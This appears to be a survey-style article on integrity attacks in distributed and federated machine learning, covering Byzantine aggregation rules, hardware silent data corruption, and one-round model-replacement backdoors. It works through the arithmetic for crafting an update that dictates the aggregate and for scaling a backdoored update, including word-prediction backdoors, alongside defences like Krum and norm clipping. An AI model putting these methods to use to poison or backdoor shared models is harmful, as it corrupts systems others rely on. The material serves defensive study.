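# Integrity attacks in distributed machine learning: one-round errors, multi-round poisoning, collusion and free-riding

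## Requesters, performers and rounds

An integrity attack in distributed machine learning occurs when a computer that does part of a machine-learning job for somebody else deliberately returns a wrong result. The requester is the party that hands out the job and receives the result. The performer, also called the executor, worker, client, peer or provider in the literature, is the party that does the computation. The job may be training, in which a program adjusts a model's internal numbers (its parameters) until the model's outputs fit a set of examples. It may also be inference, in which somebody runs a finished model on a new input, for instance to get a reply from a language model. In both cases, the requester receives numbers that it did not compute and often lacks the resources to recompute.

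### Why requesters use outside computers

Cost is the usual reason for outsourcing. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives the example of an education start-up that wants to adapt a language model with 70 billion parameters to its teaching data. The start-up lacks the hardware and perhaps the expertise, so it pays a company that has both. That company could add training examples that spread misinformation, plant a backdoor (behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker chose), or save money by training for less time than agreed. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) points out a similar problem for customers of inference services, who cannot see which model produced an answer. A provider can secretly substitute a smaller or less precise one.

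Sometimes the data cannot move, so the computation must go to the data. *Robust and Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Learning* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a hospital that sees too few lung cancer patients to train a good detector alone. It joins with other hospitals, but each must keep its scans in-house. Google's phone keyboard has the same problem with the text its users type. The common solution is federated learning, in which each participant trains on its own data and sends out only the resulting changes to the model.

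A newer motive is to pool hardware that no single organisation owns. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports training a 72-billion-parameter language model on about 1.1 trillion tokens (word fragments) over ordinary internet links, with peers free to join and leave.

These jobs are arranged in one of three ways. In the simplest, one performer does the whole job, either a complete training run or a single answer to a query. In data parallelism, many performers each hold a full copy of the model, work on different data, and return results that a server averages. Pipeline parallelism suits models too large for one machine. Each performer holds a block of consecutive layers, called a stage, and passes its output to the performer holding the next stage. During training, correction signals also travel back through the stages in reverse order. A wrong number from one stage goes straight into the next stage's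 computation, with no averaging to dilute it. *SENTINEL* (2026) treats data and pipeline parallelism as the two main ways to train language models across machines that do not trust one another, and studies systems that combine them.

### One round of training in numbers

Training adjusts the model's parameters in small steps to reduce the loss, a single number that measures the model's errors. The gradient lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. Each step moves the parameters against the gradient, and the learning rate sets the size of the step.

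Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, set out the standard distributed version. In each round the server sends the current parameters to all performers, every performer computes a gradient on a random sample of data, and the server combines what comes back:

x_new = x_old − γ · F(V₁, …, Vₙ)

Here x stands for the parameters, γ for the learning rate and Vᵢ for the vector that performer i returns. The aggregation rule F combines the n vectors into one. In ordinary training, F is the plain average, (V₁ + … + Vₙ) / n.

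Suppose a model has a single parameter w, its estimate of how many days a delivery takes, and w starts at 2. Three performers each hold one past delivery, of 3, 4 and 5 days. With the squared error (w − y)² as the loss, where y is the true number of days, each gradient is 2(w − y), so the performers return −2, −4 and −6. The average is −4, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the new value of w is 2 + 0.4 = 2.4. The mean squared error falls from about 4.67 to about 3.23, and further rounds move w towards 4, the mean of the three deliveries. If the performer with the five-day delivery returns +18 instead of −6, the average becomes +4 and w drops to 1.6, so one false gradient reverses the update without changing its size.

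Sending a gradient after every step is slow, so performers often take several steps on their own and return only the total change. After two steps at the same learning rate, the performer with the five-day delivery would have moved w from 2 to 2.6 and then to 3.08, a change of 1.08. The total change with its sign reversed is called a pseudo-gradient because it takes the gradient's place in the formula. The peers in *Covenant-72B* exchanged compressed pseudo-gradients infrequently. Here, "update" means either a gradient or a pseudo-gradient.

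### A taxonomy of attacks

*Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (Xing, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) surveys cryptographic proofs that a performer followed the agreed computation. Its threat model divides attackers by role. A malicious requester attacks privacy by trying to find out whether a given record was among a performer's data, or to rebuild the data from the updates. A malicious performer attacks integrity, and integrity attacks include "any deliberate submission of incorrect results". A requester may also recruit some performers to spy on others.

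They then divide integrity attacks into single-round and multi-round attacks. In a single-round attack, the performer "manipulates results in one specific round while behaving normally in others". A multi-round attack involves "selectively poisoning a subset of rounds", which allows subtler manipulation. Attackers may also collude with other malicious performers. They name poisoning and free-riding as common forms of integrity attack. Poisoning makes the model learn incorrect patterns, through false training data or direct changes to the parameters. Free-riders "submit results and complete tasks without performing the required computations", for instance by copying another performer's result, and collect the reward.

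How often a performer cheats, why it cheats, and how many partners it has can vary independently. The multi-round definition combines the first two, because it is worded as if anyone who cheats in several rounds does so to poison the model. A free-rider can also cheat in several rounds, for example by skipping work in half of them.

| | Poisoning | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|
| One round, alone | A performer returns one enormous gradient late in training and throws the model off course. | A performer whose machine is busy sends last round's update again. |
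| One round, with partners | Four performers each send a quarter of a backdoor in the same round, so that no single update stands out. | One performer computes, and a friend hands in a copy for that round. |
| Several rounds, alone | A performer adds a small error in the same direction in every tenth round. | A performer sends back the model it received, barely altered, until the job ends. |
| Several rounds, with partners | Ten accounts under one operator push the model the same way in every round. | Five performers take turns to compute, share the result, and all claim full pay. |

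The two columns differ in motive, but the damage can overlap. If the performer with the five-day delivery sends 0 to avoid work, the average gradient is −2 and w reaches 2.2 instead of 2.4. Learning slows but continues in the right direction. Sending nothing would have the same effect, because the server that Blanchard and colleagues describe counts a missing reply as zero. However, a performer who sends nothing does not ask to be paid.

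Guo and colleagues divide poisoning further, by aim and by method. Compromise attacks ruin the model's general performance, while backdoor attacks leave it intact on normal inputs. In data poisoning, the attacker feeds false examples into an otherwise proper computation, whereas in model poisoning the attacker alters the update itself. Including backdoors fills a gap, because Xing and colleagues describe poisoning as something that degrades performance, and a good backdoor doesn't change the usual accuracy scores.

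### Designed errors in a single round

Xing and colleagues add that a single-round attack serves "primarily to introduce random errors". That description fits a faulty machine better than a deliberate attacker, who gains little from a modest random error. Honest gradients are already noisy because they are computed from random samples, so later rounds will usually correct one more stray value.

Blanchard and colleagues proved that under plain averaging, one performer who knows the other updates can design an error that makes the aggregate equal any vector it likes in a single round. Xing and colleagues warn that some proof schemes, which save effort by verifying only a random sample of the work, can miss a participant who submits a wrong model with a forged proof in just one round. Such a participant attacks only once because that leaves so little to find. The number of rounds affects how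 many chances a check has to catch the attacker, but it is a poor guide to how much harm was intended or done.

### What counts as a correct result

The word "incorrect" carries most of the weight in the survey's definition, and it is harder to pin down than it looks. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, use a strict test. Let θ be the parameters, s the optimizer state (what the training program remembers between steps), d the batch of data and f the declared training step. Step i is invalid whenever

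(θᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₁) ≠ f(θᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ)

Any difference makes the step wrong. This works only if f gives the same answer on every run, and it often does not on graphics processors (GPUs), which do most machine-learning work.

Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of a sum can change its result. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this in a 16-bit format whose largest value is 65,504. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 first, then 1, gives 1. Adding −65,504 and 1 first gives −65,503, which the format cannot represent, so it rounds to −65,504 and the total is 0. GPUs split long sums among thousands of threads, and different models of GPU split them differently. In another example from the same paper, one short multiplication of two lists of numbers gives 0 on Nvidia's L40S and 0.0020 on its A100, and the exact answer is 0.002. An honest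 performer with an L40S thus returns a wrong value that an auditor with an A100 cannot reproduce.

Such differences can grow. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites measurements on a model with 7 billion parameters in which differences in batch size, number of GPUs and GPU generation changed accuracy by up to nine percentage points. Engineers can get identical bits by fixing the order of every sum. The same paper reports that this reduces the speed of matrix multiplication by about 20% in one implementation, and that the developers of the language model DeepSeek-V4 made their training software deterministic from end to end. Badash and colleagues instead simulate the GPU's arithmetic on an ordinary processor, without changing the GPU programs. They reproduced large matrix multiplications bit for bit for the GPU types they tested, provided they knew which type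 had been used.

Yao and colleagues count a result as correct if it falls within a tolerance set for each operation in the model, rather than requiring identical bits. They compare a worst-case tolerance, derived from the rules of computer arithmetic, with one based on measurements of how much results from honest GPUs differ. For transformers, the networks behind language models, the measured tolerance is 100 to 1,000 times tighter. When they designed perturbations to stay within the tolerances, up to 2.4% of the attempts on one language model succeeded against the worst-case tolerance and none against the measured one.

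Badash and colleagues object that a rule-of-thumb tolerance has no formal guarantee, and that a malicious provider could hide harmful changes among the rounding differences. The attack tests in *TAO* partly address this objection for a trained model that gives one answer at a time. The objection is harder to address for training, which chains thousands of steps, because a deviation that is harmless in one step could be repeated in all the rest.

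Correct updates vary much more because of differences in data than because of rounding. In the delivery example, −2, −4 and −6 are all correct, although one is three times another. Blanchard and colleagues therefore define a correct update as a random estimate that equals the true gradient on average. A single value is not enough to tell whether an update meets this definition. An honest performer can also fail to meet it, since the same paper lists biased data samples among the possible causes of faulty behaviour. For example, a hospital with unusual patients may compute its update perfectly and still look like an attacker.

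Conversely, Xing and colleagues note that a participant with a dishonest dataset can run the agreed computation on it and produce a valid proof. They call the results of machine learning "generally non-deterministic" and want a verifier to grade results instead of only accepting or rejecting them, since two properly trained models can differ in quality. But a quality grade does not show whether anyone cheated. For that purpose, a result is correct if the performer ran the agreed procedure on the agreed data and returned numbers within the range that hardware produces in an honest run. A requester who holds the data can check all of this with extra work, but one who has left the data with the performers can do little more than compare their updates with one another.

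### The Byzantine model

Most theory about such comparisons uses a threat model from distributed computing. A Byzantine performer is one that may send anything. *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (Bouhata, Moumen and colleagues, 2022) ranks Byzantine failure as more severe than three other kinds: a crash, a missing response, and a response that comes too early or too late. The cause may be malice or a temporary malfunction, so Byzantine failures include more than integrity attacks, which are deliberate. In the version that Blanchard and colleagues brought to machine learning, up to f of the n performers are Byzantine and may work together, and the server is reliable.

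The model limits the number of attackers. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) requires n − 2f > 0, where f of the n performers are Byzantine, so fewer than half may be attackers. If five of ten performers return values near +1 and the other five return values near −1, no one can tell from the values alone which group is honest. Even when attackers are fewer than half, the protection weakens as f grows. Bareilles and colleagues measure the worst-case squared distance between an aggregation rule's output and the honest average, relative to the variance of the honest updates. No rule can push this ratio below f / (n − 2f), which for ten performers is 1/8 with one attacker and 2 with four.

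Some systems do not need an honest majority. In *Supervised Distributed Computing* (2026), a supervisor picks workers at random for each task, and each pick is an adversary with probability at most β, which can exceed one half. The system's protection depends on random choices that the adversary cannot predict.

Papers usually assume that the attacker knows a great deal. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) assumes that Byzantine machines know all the data, every program in the system and even the random bits the server generates. *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)* (2020) describes the adversary as "omniscient but not omnipotent", meaning that it can delay honest messages for a while but cannot alter them. A defence that holds against an all-knowing attacker also holds against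 one that knows less. An attack should worry a requester more if it requires little knowledge. The attack in *A Little Is Enough* (2019) needs only the corrupted workers' data, assuming that all workers' data follow the same distribution.

The assumption about identity has two parts. Performers must be distinguishable, so that nobody can send messages in another's name or pose as many participants at once (a Sybil attack). *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* secures this by letting honest nodes authenticate the source of each message. Much of the theory also assumes that the same performers stay Byzantine throughout training. Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024) criticise this second part in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, because real workers come and go, a software update can open or close a security hole, and an attacker may behave well for a time to escape detection. They note earlier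 work showing that training cannot be guaranteed to converge if the Byzantine identities change in every round. Their method stays close to the best known convergence rate as long as the number of rounds with a change grows no faster than the square root of the total, which for 10,000 rounds is on the order of 100. Both parts of the assumption are harder to maintain in an open network like the one behind *Covenant-72B*, because an operator who can leave freely may also come back under a new name.

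The Byzantine model was designed to protect the learning process, and it fits the free-riding column of the table poorly. A free-rider who copies an honest neighbour's gradient returns a vector that is accurate by any statistical test, so an aggregation rule has no basis for rejecting it. The model also helps little when a requester has only one performer (n = 1), because a single attacker is then a majority and the requester has to check the work itself.

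## One wrong gradient in one round

Blanchard and colleagues proved that one performer can choose the outcome of a round under any linear aggregation rule, of which the plain average is one. Such a rule multiplies each update by a fixed non-zero weight λ and adds up the results:

F = λ₁V₁ + … + λₙVₙ

Suppose performer n is the attacker and wants F to equal some vector U. It sets the right-hand side equal to U and solves for the one term it controls:

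Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ

This update cancels the other updates and makes the server's result equal U. In a plain average every weight is 1/n, so the formula becomes n·U minus the sum of the other updates. With nine honest gradients of 1 and a target of −1, the attacker must send 10 × (−1) − 9 = −19. The server then computes (9 − 19)/10 = −1, which moves the model in the opposite direction to the honest gradients' update.

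Unequal weights don't help, because an attacker with a small weight can send a larger vector. A weight of zero would stop the attack, but the requester would have to know which performer is the attacker. To set the average exactly, the attacker needs to know the sum of the other updates, but a rough estimate is often enough. Suppose there are ten performers and the attacker wants an average of −1. If it expects the honest gradients to add up to 9 and they add up to 10, the average is −0.9.

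The attack's weakness is that it requires an unusually large update. An update of −19 already looks odd next to nine 1s, and a lone attacker among 1,000 performers would have to send −1,999 to get the same result. Robust aggregation rules exploit this by comparing the updates with one another.

### Removing the outlier

In one simple rule, the server picks the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Blanchard and colleagues show that this rule withstands one attacker but not two. Suppose eight honest performers send 1, one attacker sends −99, and a second attacker sends −10.11, the average of all ten numbers. The second attacker's total squared distance is about 8,889, against 10,123 for each honest performer, so the server picks −10.11.

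Their own rule, Krum, leaves distant updates out of the comparison. The requester first sets f, the number of attackers to guard against. The server then works as follows:

1. It computes the squared distance between every pair of updates.
2. For each update, it adds up the n − f − 2 smallest of these distances. The sum is the update's score.
3. It uses the update with the lowest score and discards the rest.

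With ten performers and f = 1, Krum scores each gradient by summing its squared distances to its seven nearest neighbours. Each honest gradient of 1 is identical to eight others, so it scores 0, while −19 scores 7 × 20² = 2,800. Krum picks the gradient with the lowest score, so it returns 1. It also rejects the pair above, because with f = 2 the honest gradients still score 0 and −10.11 scores about 741.

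The proof for Krum requires 2f + 2 < n, which allows at most three attackers among ten performers. It also requires honest gradients to agree closely. With one attacker among ten performers, the formula in the paper implies that an honest gradient's typical distance from the true gradient must be below about 21% of the true gradient's length. Performers can halve this distance by using four times as many examples per gradient. But the true gradient shrinks as training approaches a minimum, so the condition gets harder to meet.

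*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analysed two rules that treat each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median sorts the values that the performers returned for a parameter and takes the middle one, or the mean of the middle two. The trimmed mean drops a fraction β of the values at each end and averages the rest. In the example, the sorted values are −19 followed by nine 1s, so the fifth and sixth are both 1 and the median is 1. With β = 0.1, the trimmed mean drops −19 and one of the 1s, and the other eight average 1.

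Identical honest gradients make the test too easy, so the last column below uses gradients of 0.6, 0.7 and so on up to 1.4, which also average 1.

| Rule | Nine gradients of 1 and one of −19 | Gradients from 0.6 to 1.4 and one of −19 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −1 | −1 |
| Krum, f = 1 | 1 | 0.9, 1.0 or 1.1 (their scores tie) |
| Median | 1 | 0.95 |
| Trimmed mean, β = 0.1 | 1 | 0.95 |

The attacker still shifts the median and the trimmed mean by 0.05, but sending −19 million would not shift them any further. However, an attacker can repeat such small shifts over many rounds.

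Yin and colleagues proved a bound on the remaining error. Suppose m performers hold k examples each, and a fraction α of the performers are attackers. For strongly convex problems, where the loss is shaped like a single bowl, the trimmed mean's error is on the order of α/√k + 1/√(mk), ignoring logarithmic factors and the number of parameters. No method can improve on that rate. The median's error has an extra 1/k term, which matters when each performer has little data. But the trimmed mean works only if β is at least α, so the requester has to guess an upper limit on the share of attackers.

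They also tested the rules on images of handwritten digits. The bad machines replaced each label y with 9 − y and then computed their gradients properly, so they sent no extreme values. With one bad machine in ten, a neural network's accuracy fell from 94.3% to 77.3% under plain averaging. Accuracy was 87.4% with the median and 90.7% with the trimmed mean. The bad machines sent wrong gradients in every round, so a single bad round would do less damage than these figures show.

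Another of their experiments had only one round, so there were no later rounds to correct an error. Ten machines each trained a simpler model to completion and sent it in, and one of them had random labels. Averaging the models gave 83.7% accuracy and taking the median gave 89.0%, compared with 91.8% when all ten machines were honest.

### Small, huge and missing updates

A small random error usually fades as training continues. In the delivery example, each honest round removes a fifth of the distance between w and its target of 4. The false gradient of +18 left w at 1.6 instead of 2.4. After two honest rounds, w reaches 2.46, so the attack delayed training by about two rounds. After 20 honest rounds, only about 1% of any such error remains.

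By the same arithmetic, even an error of 100,000 days would shrink below 0.1 in 62 rounds. A neural network may not recover this way, because its loss isn't a single bowl and a large error can move the parameters to a region from which the usual steps don't lead back. The error may also produce numbers too large for the computer to store. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, fine-tuned a language model on defective computers and saw sudden jumps in the loss. Models recovered from jumps in the middle of training, but one jump near the end left a model with zero accuracy on its test. A requester who regularly saves copies of the model (checkpoints) can undo a huge error by going back to the last good copy, if somebody notices the error.

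A missing update does much less harm, because counting it as zero only shortens the step. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta in which a group of machines that rejoins after a failure deliberately sends a zero gradient while it loads the current model. Tests on 256 GPUs showed no significant effect on the final model's quality.

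A malformed update is dangerous only if the server uses it. Computers mark the result of an undefined operation, such as 0/0, as NaN ("not a number"), and any sum that includes NaN is also NaN. A single NaN entry in one update therefore makes the average for that parameter NaN, and the next round's computation can spread it through the model. The server can find these entries with a simple test and treat the whole update as missing.

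### Hardware that computes wrong values

Honest performers can unknowingly return wrong gradients, for example because of silent data corruption, in which hardware produces a wrong result without reporting an error. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of two language models, error-correcting codes protect a GPU's memory but not its arithmetic circuits. During one of those training runs, a single machine with faulty arithmetic increased the length of the overall gradient to about a million.

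Ma and colleagues made the first detailed study of real faults of this kind in language-model training. They obtained fifteen computers that had failed a cloud provider's tests and paired each with a healthy one. The two computers in each pair trained the same model on the same data, with software that fixed the order of every operation, so any difference came from the defect. In a layer-by-layer comparison, three of the fifteen made no errors, while the worst got 2.9% of the values in one type of computation wrong. Some values were off by very large factors, but the error over a whole gradient never exceeded 5.1% of the correct gradient's length.

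During training from scratch, the loss on all fifteen defective machines was almost identical to the loss on healthy ones, but the parameters drifted steadily away from those of the healthy machines' models. The models were settling into different solutions of similar quality. After fine-tuning, most models did about as well as those from healthy machines, and their answers differed no more than if the training data had been shuffled differently. The exception was the model with zero accuracy, whose healthy counterpart scored 90.8%. Each defective machine trained a whole model alone and could err at any step, so this was a harsher test than averaging one bad update with many good ones.

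Simulations help explain why outcomes vary so much. In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) carried out 7,664 training runs with faults modelled on the circuits of Nvidia's H100 GPU. Training withstood infrequent faults, but faults in certain circuits and number formats made it diverge even at moderate rates. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that the location of a fault matters when a model computes its output. Faults at this stage did lasting damage if they hit the queries and keys, the vectors a transformer uses to decide which words bear on each other. In the backward computation of gradients, the sizes of the numbers mattered more than the location of the fault.

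Such faults occur regularly in large training runs. Ma and colleagues note that they interrupted the training of Meta's Llama 3 six times in 54 days, and that Google estimated one every week or two for Gemini. More recently, Salpekar and colleagues counted 678 unexpected interruptions in a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. They attributed 37 of these (5.5%) to numerical problems or silent corruption and traced all 37 to seven machines. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than 10 million.

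Most faults don't interrupt training, so counting interruptions underestimates how often faults occur. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) checked computations while ByteDance's models were training. Across 35 million GPU-hours, they found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, only three of which had caused a visible failure. That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days on a job with 10,000 GPUs. The true rate may be higher, because the system checked only a sample of some operations and did not cover others.

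Checking for NaN or infinite values would miss most silent data corruption. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), a study of simulated GPU faults, only 1% of 600 million corrupted values were NaN or infinite. Recomputation is more reliable. Lei and colleagues use checksums that take little compute to flag suspicious operations, then repeat them when the GPU would otherwise be idle. They also compare results from calculations that training already performs twice. Together, these checks slowed training by 0.86%. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026), Altenbernd and Wiesner instead watch for suspicious parameter updates and repeat the latest training step when they find one. This limited the damage from injected faults in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters.

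### Telling a fault from an attack

After a single wrong gradient, a requester usually can't tell whether the cause was a hardware fault or an attack, because the wrong value itself is poor evidence. On one faulty GPU that Lei and colleagues examined, a multiplication that should have given −8.58 × 10²⁰ sometimes gave a number near zero, sometimes infinity, and sometimes a large number with the opposite sign. An attacker could send any of these values and blame the hardware.

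Repeating the computation on a healthy machine can show that the result was wrong, but not why. Repeating it on the suspect machine may not reproduce the error. Lei and colleagues ran the same small training job 50 times on a GPU known to be faulty, and only one run went wrong. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) found defective GPUs whose error rates on replay ranged from 100% down to one in 100 million. They report that standard stress tests miss more than 60% of defective devices. A requester would therefore expect a correct answer the second time from many faulty machines, and also from an attacker who knows that somebody is checking.

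The pattern of errors within an update can help distinguish a fault from an attack. Hardware faults often leave local traces, like Meta's 32 neighbouring parameters. Such a fault is very unlikely to produce an update that reverses the average across millions of parameters, as the −19 attack would. But a programming mistake, such as a flipped sign, could also affect every parameter. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), which contains the published version of the impossibility result, lists software bugs among the causes of Byzantine failures. An aggregation rule doesn't need to distinguish bugs from attacks, because it limits the damage in the same way whatever the cause.

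The cause does matter if the requester wants to withhold payment or expel someone. Further errors can help identify it, because every hardware fault that Lei and colleagues confirmed eventually recurred on the same GPU, after seconds to days. Recurrence makes a defect more plausible but doesn't rule out a patient attacker. In either case, the requester has reason to stop using the machine. Punishing performers for a single wrong result would be hard to justify, because at the rate measured at ByteDance, an entirely honest network of 10,000 GPUs would produce a suspect about every eight days.

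## A backdoor planted in a single round

A requester who tests the model afterwards will notice the damage from a reversed gradient. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) used similar arithmetic to plant a backdoor. Its attack, model replacement, makes the server adopt the attacker's backdoored model. An image classifier might then label cars with racing stripes as birds, or a phone keyboard might complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". Any user who types the phrase sets off the backdoor, without anyone tampering with the input.

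### Replacing the shared model

In each round, the server picks m of its N clients. If G is the shared model and Δᵢ is the update from client i, the new model is

G_new = G + (η / N) · (Δ₁ + … + Δₘ)

Here η is the server's learning rate. With η = N/m, the model moves by the plain average of the updates, and a lower η makes it move more slowly.

Suppose client m is the attacker. It starts from G and trains on a mixture of ordinary and mislabelled examples, which gives it a backdoored model X. It wants G_new to equal X, so it solves for its own update:

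Δₘ = (N / η) · (X − G) − (Δ₁ + … + Δₘ₋₁)

This is the formula of Blanchard and colleagues with a working model as the target. The attacker can't see the other updates, but late in training it can ignore them. By then the shared model has learned what the clients' data have in common. The remaining honest updates reflect the peculiarities of each client's data, so they point in different directions and mostly cancel. That leaves

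Δₘ ≈ (N / η) · (X − G)

The attacker therefore multiplies the change it wants by the number of clients divided by the server's learning rate.

Suppose there are 100 clients, η = 1, and a parameter is 4.0 in G and 4.3 in X. An unscaled update of 0.3 would move the parameter by only 0.003. A scaled update of 30 would move it by 0.3. If nine honest updates add up to 0.5, the parameter would end at 4.305. Early in training, the nine honest updates might be −1 each, and the parameter would end at 4.21. The attacker would miss its target, and more large honest updates would follow in the next rounds.

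The scaling factor doesn't have to be exact. Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured backdoor accuracy, the share of trigger inputs that produce the attacker's answer, in a word-prediction test where the correct factor was 100. They found that smaller factors still gave high backdoor accuracy and that larger ones did not break the model's ordinary accuracy.

### Results of the one-round attack

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the attack on two tasks. For image classification, they divided CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, unevenly among 100 clients and selected ten per round. For word prediction, they treated 83,293 Reddit users as clients and selected 100 per round. One attacker took part in one round, and 95 honest rounds followed.

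On both tasks, backdoor accuracy jumped to almost 100% right after the attack, then gradually declined. Accuracy on ordinary inputs did not fall. An attacker who trained on mislabelled data but sent the result without scaling it failed to plant the backdoor in one round. In another test, a single update planted ten word-prediction backdoors. Each reached at least 90% accuracy, and accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by less than 1%.

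Some backdoors lasted longer than others. A backdoor triggered by cars in front of a striped wall worked better than one triggered by green cars, possibly because green cars look more like the honest clients' photographs. Even a fairly weak backdoor, which completed "like driving" with "Jeep", stayed effective for more than 20 rounds. The image backdoors first weakened and then partly recovered without help from the attacker. According to the paper, honest training first moved the model out of the small region around X and later brought it to another solution that also contained the backdoor.

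The image experiments favoured the attacker in two ways. Only the attacker had pictures with the backdoor feature, so no honest client could train the model to classify them correctly. The test set for each backdoor also consisted of 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of just three photographs. The near-perfect score shows that the model reliably misclassified those pictures, but it is weaker evidence that the model would misclassify new photographs of striped cars.

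### How honest training erases a backdoor

*Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) explains why a backdoor fades, using the example of one that depends on a single parameter. The attacker raises the parameter's value and then stops participating. Nothing in the honest clients' training keeps the value high, and if the ordinary task uses the parameter, any of their updates may lower it. The chance that the backdoor survives therefore falls with every round.

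An attacker who poisons only one round gives the server a single chance to catch the attack, but can't repair the backdoor later, as a returning attacker can. In the Reddit experiment, controlling eight clients, about 0.01% of the total, was enough to keep backdoor accuracy at an average of 50% over 100 rounds.

The timing of the attack also affects how long the backdoor lasts. Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted the "delicious" backdoor at different points in a 10,000-round training run. It faded quickly when planted in the very early rounds, but tended to last a long time when planted after round 1,000. A requester who stops training soon after the attacker's round would release the model with the backdoor almost intact.

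Zhang and colleagues measured how quickly a backdoor faded on a similar Reddit task with 8,000 devices, ten per round. With the standard attack, backdoor accuracy fell below 50% within 11 rounds of the attacker's departure and reached zero after 24. Backdoors with shorter trigger phrases, which are more likely to turn up in honest text, faded faster. Accuracy stayed above 50% for 78 rounds with a three-word trigger, 54 with a two-word trigger and 32 with a one-word trigger. However, in all these experiments the attacker took part in at least 40 rounds, because the server limited the size of its updates. The figures therefore give only a rough idea of how fast a one-round backdoor would fade.

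The server's learning rate also affects how quickly a backdoor fades. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found in *BackFed*, a set of standardised tests of attacks and defences, that a higher rate makes the model learn a backdoor faster but also lose it faster once the attack stops. They recommend a rate of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means adopting the full average update.

Later attacks aimed to make backdoors last:

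- The attack that Zhang and colleagues introduced kept backdoor accuracy above 50% for 67 rounds on the task where the standard attack had lasted 11, and above zero for more than 170.
- On a set of traffic-sign images, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Traditional Threats*, reported a success rate more than 50% above that of an earlier attack, 120 rounds after the attack had ended.
- In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), malicious clients took part for 400 rounds and then left. Backdoor accuracy stayed high during the honest training that followed, while two older attacks faded.
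- *STAIN-FL* (2026) compared continuous attacks with occasional ones. Backdoors from continuous attacks took 53 honest rounds to settle below 25% accuracy, and those from occasional attacks took 250.

Most of the evidence for this durability involves attackers who had many rounds to work in, so it doesn't show that a backdoor planted in a single round would last as long.

### Clipping each update

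Since model replacement needs a very large update, the server can respond by limiting the length of every update, a defence known as norm clipping. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, tested it with the rule

clipped Δ = Δ / max(1, ‖Δ‖ / M)

Here ‖Δ‖ is the update's length and M is the maximum length allowed. The server shrinks any update longer than M to length M, keeping its direction, and leaves the rest unchanged. In the one-parameter example, setting M = 3 would shrink the attacker's update from 30 to 3, so the parameter would move by 0.03 instead of 0.3.

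Their test used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to read certain people's 7s as 1s, and honest clients could hold correctly labelled examples of the same 7s. One attacker took part in every round and knew the limit, M. With M = 3, a single client could shift the model by about 3/30 = 0.1 per round. That limit stopped the attack with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, but M = 5 did not stop it. Adding a little random noise to the model on the server at M = 5 weakened the attack further. An attacker with only one round would find M = 3 even harder to overcome, since it could take only one such step.

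Dao and colleagues compared one-round and repeated attacks on CIFAR-10. When the attacker controlled 10% of the clients and used all of them in the same round, clipping cut backdoor accuracy from 99.4% to zero. When the malicious clients instead attacked whenever the server selected them over 300 rounds, clipping cut it only from 58.2% to 48.9%. The repeated attack didn't depend on oversized updates, so clipping had little to remove. Outlier filters also gave mixed results. Krum did well against the repeated attack, but the one-round attack still reached 75.8% backdoor accuracy because the attacker's scaled updates resembled one another.

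Clipping does little harm if honest updates are short. In the digit experiment, about 90% of them had a length below 2 in most rounds, so a limit of 3 rarely affected them. Clipping works less well for word prediction. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated the digit experiment and extended it to other data. On Reddit comments, a limit of 10 still left backdoor accuracy at 60% to 70%. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that limits and noise strong enough to defeat their word-prediction attack also greatly reduced the model's ordinary accuracy. With weaker settings and 1,000 clients per round, the attack still worked on some phrases if 50 of those clients were malicious and shared the backdoor among them.

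A tight limit also penalizes clients with unusual data the most, because the same data that makes their honest updates useful may make those updates long. Sun and colleagues give no general method for choosing M, and a requester who doesn't know how long honest updates normally are could easily set it too high or too low.

Clipping can also conflict with privacy. Because a single update can reveal something about a client's data, many federated systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates. The server can't measure the length of each update, so clipping has to run on the clients' devices, where an attacker can skip it. Sun and colleagues suggest that clients could prove cryptographically that their updates are short enough, but doing this efficiently was still a research problem in 2019.

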